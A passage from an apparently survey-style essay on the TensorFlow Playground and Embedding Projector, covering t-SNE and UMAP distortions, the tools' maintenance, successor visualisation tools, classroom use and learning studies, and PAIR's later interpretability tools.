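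Bergam and colleagues proved that better settings cannot fix part of the problem. Adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels out of the fraction. In the earlier example, the squared distances were 1, 4 and 9. Adding 100 to each gives distances of about 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. The farthest neighbour was three times as far away as the nearest and is now only 4% farther, yet t-SNE treats the two cases identically. Every clustered dataset therefore has an "impostor", a dataset with almost no separation between its clusters but exactly the same possible t-SNE pictures. They built one from measurements of 2,638 cells. They also proved that t-SNE cannot draw one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers inside ordinary clusters.

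The Projector's neighbour list partly addresses this. An impostor has the same neighbours in the same order as the original, so users could detect it from the list only by the distances printed beside the names. Users have to read those distances because every point has a nearest neighbour, even in pure noise. By a rough calculation, the 500 random points in the Distill test typically lie about 14 units apart, and a point's nearest neighbour is still about 11 units away. The list also covers only one point at a time, so it is a poor way to check the number of clusters.

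The linear views have a different weakness, which is that they can make distant points look close together, as the point (2, 3, 7) showed. A linear projection onto perpendicular axes can shrink distances but never stretch them, so two points that are far apart along a PCA axis are also far apart in the original data. With the 100-dimensional random data, a three-dimensional PCA view would leave out more than 90% of the variance. According to the Distill article, the t-SNE picture of that dataset at perplexity 30 is more accurate than any linear projection because it spreads the points out evenly.

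Running the algorithm again can fail to expose false patterns in a projection. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets, always with the same settings. On one dataset, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On another, a featureless three-dimensional cloud, the runs were almost identical and all showed the same false patches of high and low density. Adding a little random noise to the data before each run and taking the median position of each point reduced the false patterns. At 1% and 5% noise, this had little effect on standard measures of quality, but larger amounts damaged local detail. The Projector has no such feature, although users could make noisy copies of their data and load them one by one.

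Researchers disagree about how much to trust even the local detail in a projection. *Ptolemy* (2026), which uses UMAP to map data analyses, treats closeness between near neighbours as reliable and takes long distances to mean only that two items are unrelated. Bergam and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Snoeck and others that, for almost all possible inputs, any method that draws data in a fixed small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods. Real embeddings are not typical of all possible inputs, so both positions can be right, but it is safer to check the neighbour list when two points look related.

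Such misreadings are common in published work. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts often interpreted the distances between clusters in projections that do not preserve them. Nylund and colleagues cite a large American genome study whose UMAP plot appeared to divide people neatly by self-reported race. Critics objected that the plot falsely implied a biological basis for race.

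Luus's version of t-SNE, an addition to the Projector, lets users label some points and then pulls points with the same label together. This clears space and makes the remaining points easier to label. Luus demonstrated it on about 2,000 images of handwritten letters and on radio signals from the SETI Institute, but did not measure the time saved. The method is a reasonable aid to labelling, but it would be circular to treat the tighter clusters as evidence that the labels fit the data, because the labels helped produce them.

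Smilkov and colleagues' interviews support their choice of tasks, and the Smart Reply example shows that the tool can reveal something its developers had not expected. The researchers did not test whether people reached better conclusions with the Projector than with fixed plots.

### The Projector today and its successors

The standalone site was still online in September 2026, but development has largely stopped. The Projector is part of TensorBoard, TensorFlow's dashboard for inspecting models, and TensorFlow's *Releases* credits a single outside contributor with most of the improvements in versions 2.13 and 2.14. In May 2024, bonseong11's *Isolate point* reported that images no longer matched their labels after the user isolated a group. A TensorBoard maintainer reproduced the fault with the Projector's own sample data but could not say when anyone would look into it, because the people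 who had worked on the tool had left the team. In March 2026, Kuppala and Witcher's *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* announced that Google would limit its work on TensorBoard to security and bug fixes, updates to the software it depends on, and critical fixes from outside contributors.

Smilkov and colleagues listed comparing two embeddings as future work for the Projector. Heimerl, Kralj and colleagues (2019) took this up in *embComp*, which compares neighbourhoods because the coordinates of separately trained embeddings do not correspond. The tool counts how many nearest neighbours an item keeps from one embedding to the other and shows how far the lost ones have moved. One example compared two embeddings of 5,402 visualisation researchers, based on co-authorship. Many researchers kept 9 to 15 of their 15 nearest neighbours. Those who kept two or fewer had mostly published very little, so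 the algorithms had little information about where to place them.

A cloud of a million points is too dense to explore by clicking, so *WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) divides the picture into squares, extracts typical keywords from each and shows broader or narrower summaries as the user zooms. Summarising 1.8 million texts at three levels of detail took about 55 seconds on a laptop. Apple's *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) is faster, drawing 4 million artificial points at 60 frames a second on an M1 Pro computer and more than 10 million at 25. It also links the cloud to charts and a table, so a user who has loaded 196,630 wine reviews can select highly rated cheap wines in a chart and see where they lie in the embedding.

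Embedding Atlas is the better choice for someone with millions of items and a lot of information about each. Neither Embedding Atlas nor WizMap has been tested in a user study, so the case for both rests on features, speed and worked examples, much as it did for the Projector. Both tools mainly show two-dimensional maps, usually made with UMAP, and so inherit its distortions. They can display coordinates computed elsewhere, but the Projector can build an axis between two searches itself.

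## Use in teaching and influence on PAIR's later tools

### The Playground in courses

Google built several exercises in its free online Machine Learning Crash Course around the Playground. In the older exercises, including those on XOR and the spiral, students experiment fairly freely and sometimes retrain an unchanged network to see how much the result varies. The revised course guides them more closely. Its newer page of neural-network exercises has two interactive diagrams, and the first shows numbers instead of heatmaps. All three inputs are set to zero, and learners have to predict what will happen before they run the network, add a layer or change a weight. Changing a weight to 5 has no visible effect, because 5 times zero is zero. Google uses this to point out that a unit's calculation can change while its value stays the same.

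The second diagram is much closer to the Playground. Learners add layers and units, choose a learning rate and an activation function, and train the network until both the training loss and the test loss are below 0.2. Google's solution is one hidden layer of three ReLU units with a learning rate of 0.01. The fixed target helps beginners know when they have finished. Unlike in the older exercises, however, Google tells learners who miss the target to try different settings, although training the same network again from new random weights might be enough.

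In American schools, the Playground is mainly for older students. AI4K12 recommends it for grades 11 and 12 in the *TensorFlow Playground* entry of its resource list for teachers, and notes that it trains fast enough for live demonstrations. In *Learning to Think Like A Neuron in Middle School*, Touretzky, Gardner-McCune and colleagues (2025) call it excellent for advanced high-school students but too complex for younger ones.

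Some courses for adults use TensorFlow Playground as a first step before programming. HSF Training's *Exercise 1*, from a machine-learning course for particle physicists, asks students to find the smallest network that fits each dataset, and then the smallest set of input features that can replace the hidden layers. Students also train an oversized network on an easy problem with L1 regularisation, which tends to push unneeded weights to zero, so they can watch many of the connections fade. The stated purpose is for students to get comfortable with neural networks "(and how they fail)" before coding them.

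Other people have adapted the Playground to their own subjects. Matt Hall and Evan Bianco of Agile Scientific made a version for geologists, in which a network can learn to tell sandstone from shale by the rock's density and the speed of sound waves through it. Its users can upload their own data and see the trained network written out as a Python function. On 7 May 2025, TensorFlow's repository for the Playground had 12,353 stars, which work like bookmarks, and 2,614 forks, or copies. These figures indicate interest among programmers but don't measure how many classes use the site.

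*From Tinkering to Engineering* (2021) criticises the Playground for encouraging users to find settings by "guess and check", which wastes computing time and can produce networks that are larger than necessary. To address this, it presents TFMeter, a copy of the Playground that adds measurements of how much a network can memorise and how well it generalises. *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* (2025) models its visualisation of quantum machine learning on the Playground.

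*Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks Using Interactive Simulations* describes a browser-based extension of TensorFlow Playground for research on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. Users can compare two networks that are identical except that one contains a trojan, and measure how fully each uses its units. The tool is close to the "research playgrounds" that Smilkov and colleagues hoped for.

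Teachers who rely on the original site have no guarantee that Google will maintain it. According to Google's *About TensorFlow Playground*, the site is not an official product and Google does not support it, although Google refers users to its Crash Course for instructions.

### Do students learn from it?

The 2018 survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* called the Playground a "go-to tool" for gaining intuition about how neural networks learn. No published study appears to have measured what users learn from it, either with a comparison group or with tests before and after use. The original paper reports only how audiences and users reacted.

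The nearest thing to a direct evaluation is a survey of opinions. In *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) had 31 graduate students try seven visualisation tools for five to seven minutes each. The Playground scored 77.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 is average. The researchers' own tool, NeuroViz, scored 81.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students also ranked five of the tools, and the Playground came first for clarity and trustworthiness. Twelve students named it the most effective tool overall, more than chose any other. However, all 31 students had already studied neural networks, and the researchers did not test what they knew afterwards.

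A randomised experiment at Delft University of Technology did measure learning, but with other materials. Rențea, Migut and Krijthe (2025), in *Are Interactive Visualizations in Machine Learning Education Helping Students?*, gave 40 first-year computing students written lessons on gradient descent and PCA. Half got interactive graphics with the text and half got still pictures taken from them. Students answered the same questions before and after each lesson, and the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement each student had made:

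$$g = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A student who goes from 10% to 55% has a gain of 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. For PCA, the average gain was 0.53 with interactive graphics and 0.32 with still ones, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). For gradient descent, the gains were almost identical, at 0.50 and 0.49, even though the interactive group had an extra exercise. Students in that group adjusted six parameters by hand, which the researchers could not turn into a still picture. Motivation did not differ between the groups for either topic.

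The gradient-descent result matters most for the Playground, which also teaches that method by letting people change the learning rate and watch what happens. The result means that teachers cannot assume an interactive version will work better than good pictures, but it does not show that the Playground is ineffective. With 20 students per group, the experiment could detect only fairly large effects, and Rențea and colleagues acknowledge that one set of graphics may have been better designed than the other.

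Guidance may matter as much as interactivity. Touretzky and colleagues observed 21 seventh-graders using Neuron Sandbox, a simpler browser tool in which students set the weights and threshold of a single unit. On the first day, many were guessing despite extensive visual aids. On the second day, the teacher handed out a worksheet that split the calculation into small steps. After that, 20 of the 21 students solved the first problem, and 13 of the 15 who tried a harder one found the missing weight. The study had no control group, and the students had an extra day of practice by then, so the worksheet may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the results suggest that structured exercises like those in the Crash Course work better than leaving students to play.

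### PAIR's launch and machine learning in the browser

Viégas and Wattenberg announced PAIR on 10 July 2017, eight months after the Projector's paper came out. In *PAIR*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) described three groups the initiative would serve: engineers and researchers, professionals such as doctors and farmers, and everyday users. The announcement came with two new open-source tools, Facets Overview and Facets Dive. Overview summarises each column of a dataset, and Dive lets users arrange individual records by any combination of columns. Both were for engineers looking for problems in their training data, so they covered an earlier stage of the work than the Playground or the Projector.

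The Playground's clearest link to later work is through software for machine learning in the browser. In August 2017, Google released deeplearn.js, a JavaScript library by Daniel Smilkov and Nikhil Thorat, which became TensorFlow.js in March 2018. The 2019 paper *TensorFlow.js* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues) has 20 authors, including four of the Playground's five: Smilkov, Sculley, Viégas and Wattenberg.

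The Playground's own library could do all its calculations in ordinary JavaScript because the networks were small. Larger models need a graphics chip. When TensorFlow.js came out, web pages could generally use the chip only for drawing, through an interface called WebGL, so TensorFlow.js stored numbers as if they were the pixels of an image. It wrote each calculation as a small drawing program, which the chip ran for many pixels at once. Each pixel of the finished "image" was one number in the result. Web pages can now use the chip for general calculations through a standard called WebGPU.

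Smilkov and Thorat's team tested this with MobileNet, a network that recognises objects in pictures. On a 2014 laptop, processing one picture took 3,426 milliseconds in plain JavaScript and 49 milliseconds on the graphics chip, which they reported as a 71-fold speed-up. This made it practical to use real image models in a web page, although WebGL was 3 to 10 times slower than the software researchers normally use to program graphics chips.

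The library was soon used in teaching. Teachable Machine, a site where visitors train an image classifier with their webcam, had more than 450,000 unique visits. At MIT, Hal Abelson and Natalie Lao taught a deep-learning course in which undergraduates built models in JavaScript. Abelson was one of the two visiting academics named in PAIR's launch announcement. The library also helped with one of the Projector's problems, which was that t-SNE ran slowly in the browser. A faster approximation of the algorithm could handle tens of thousands of points interactively.

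GAN Lab (2018) is the later tool that most resembles the Playground. Minsuk Kahng and Polo Chau of Georgia Tech built it with Thorat, Viégas and Wattenberg, using TensorFlow.js. It shows the training of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake data points and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. As in the Playground, the points lie on a plane, and a heatmap shows the second network's boundary between real and fake. Unlike in the Playground, each network's task changes as the other improves, and students in Sharma and Rawassizadeh's study found this hard to follow. They gave GAN Lab a usability score of 64.9, and six of them named it the least effective tool.

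### What PAIR's later tools added

The What-If Tool let users explore models trained for real tasks instead of toy networks. Google Research's *The What-If Tool* introduced it as a TensorBoard feature that spared users from writing new code for every question about a model. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, demonstrate it with two models that use census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. In their example, the models disagree about one person. A user can change that person's capital gains and run both models again, or look up the most similar person who received the opposite prediction.

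The tool also covers fairness, which neither of the 2016 tools addressed. Users can compare error rates between groups and adjust the score needed for a favourable decision. One option gives each group the same share of favourable decisions. Wexler and colleagues warn that this can disadvantage some groups in other ways, so the tool lets users try several definitions of fairness on the same data.

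The Learning Interpretability Tool, or LIT, originally supported language models and later added other kinds. Users can see which words most influenced a prediction, or change a sentence and compare the results. They can also rotate a projection of the model's embeddings, much as in the Projector, and select points to examine in the other panels. The Projector alone could show that two sentences lie close together, but not whether the model makes similar predictions for them.

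The AI Explorables are interactive articles for general readers on topics such as fairness and privacy. A related PAIR article, "Understanding UMAP" by Andy Coenen and Adam Pearce, applies UMAP to data whose true shape is known. Readers can change the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between points, then compare the resulting picture with the original. Users of the Projector can rarely make that comparison with their own data.

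| Tool | Runs in a browser | Code needed | Response to changes | Linked views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Entirely | None | Visible during training | Network, output and loss graph |
| Embedding Projector | Entirely, on the standalone site | None once the data files exist | Immediate for searches, gradual for t-SNE | Point cloud and neighbour list |
| What-If Tool | Interface only; the model runs separately | None in TensorBoard with a compatible model, some in notebooks | After the model runs again | Data points, editor and performance charts |
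| LIT | Interface only; the model runs separately | Python code to connect a model and data | After the model runs again | Data, predictions, explanations and embeddings |
| "Understanding UMAP" | Entirely | None | Quick, on prepared examples | Original data and projection |

The two tools for real models fit the pattern less well than the articles do. Wexler and colleagues hoped that journalists and activists would use the What-If Tool, but tests showed that it suited people with some machine-learning experience, because users had to bring a trained model and a dataset. The Playground supplies both, which accounts for much of its accessibility. A code-free interface alone could not give the What-If Tool the same reach.

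PAIR's tools also differ in how much maintenance they receive and need. In August 2026, PAIR's GitHub page listed Facets as archived, meaning its code is read-only. LIT and the What-If Tool were not listed as archived, but Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded in May 2025 that the What-If Tool's repository had last changed in September 2024. The tool's TensorBoard version also depends on a program that Google now maintains but no longer actively develops. The Explorables need less upkeep because they are finished articles.

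### Did the 2016 tools set PAIR's style?

Viégas and Wattenberg, who had worked on both 2016 tools, also co-wrote the papers on TensorFlow.js, GAN Lab and the What-If Tool. Smilkov went on to work on TensorFlow.js. Because so many of the same people were involved, the earlier tools probably had some influence on the later ones. The What-If Tool also began as a prototype inside TensorBoard, which already included the Projector.

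The developers' own accounts give the 2016 tools a smaller role. Wattenberg and Viégas named neither tool in the launch announcement. Stanford HAI's *Fernanda Viégas*, a short biography, credits the team with TensorFlow.js and with tools for interpretability and fairness, but does not mention the Playground or the Projector. The TensorFlow.js paper comes closer to acknowledging a link by citing a 2016 work by Smilkov and others, probably the Playground, alongside one of Olah's essays as evidence that interactive visualisations are popular for teaching. The paper uses that work as an example of what browsers are good for, but does not say that the library grew out of it.

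Wexler and colleagues write that they wanted the What-If Tool to generalise earlier work on fairness by Moritz Hardt, Viégas and Wattenberg, and that they built its main display on Facets Dive. They compare Dive's quick switching between views with Tableau, a commercial charting program, and with Microsoft's Pivot. Their discussion of related research does not mention either 2016 tool.

The What-If Tool also departs from the Playground's most distinctive idea, showing what every unit in a network is doing. It treats the model as a closed box and shows only its inputs and outputs. Wexler and colleagues chose this approach partly because showing a model's internals would have required code specific to that model, which participants in their usability studies generally did not want. They developed the design over 15 months of studies, in which Google teams tried a prototype on their own models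 for two to three weeks. These studies explain the tool's main features better than imitation of the Playground does.

The four traits in the table are also too common to prove that the later tools grew out of the 2016 ones. ConvNetJS, Shneiderman's idea of direct manipulation and Many Eyes all came earlier, and a team familiar with them might well have built similar tools without the Playground or the Projector. The case for direct influence is fairly good for GAN Lab, which applies the Playground's way of showing training to a new kind of network, and for LIT's embedding view. For PAIR's work as a whole, the 2016 tools look more like early products of a style that Viégas and Wattenberg already had.
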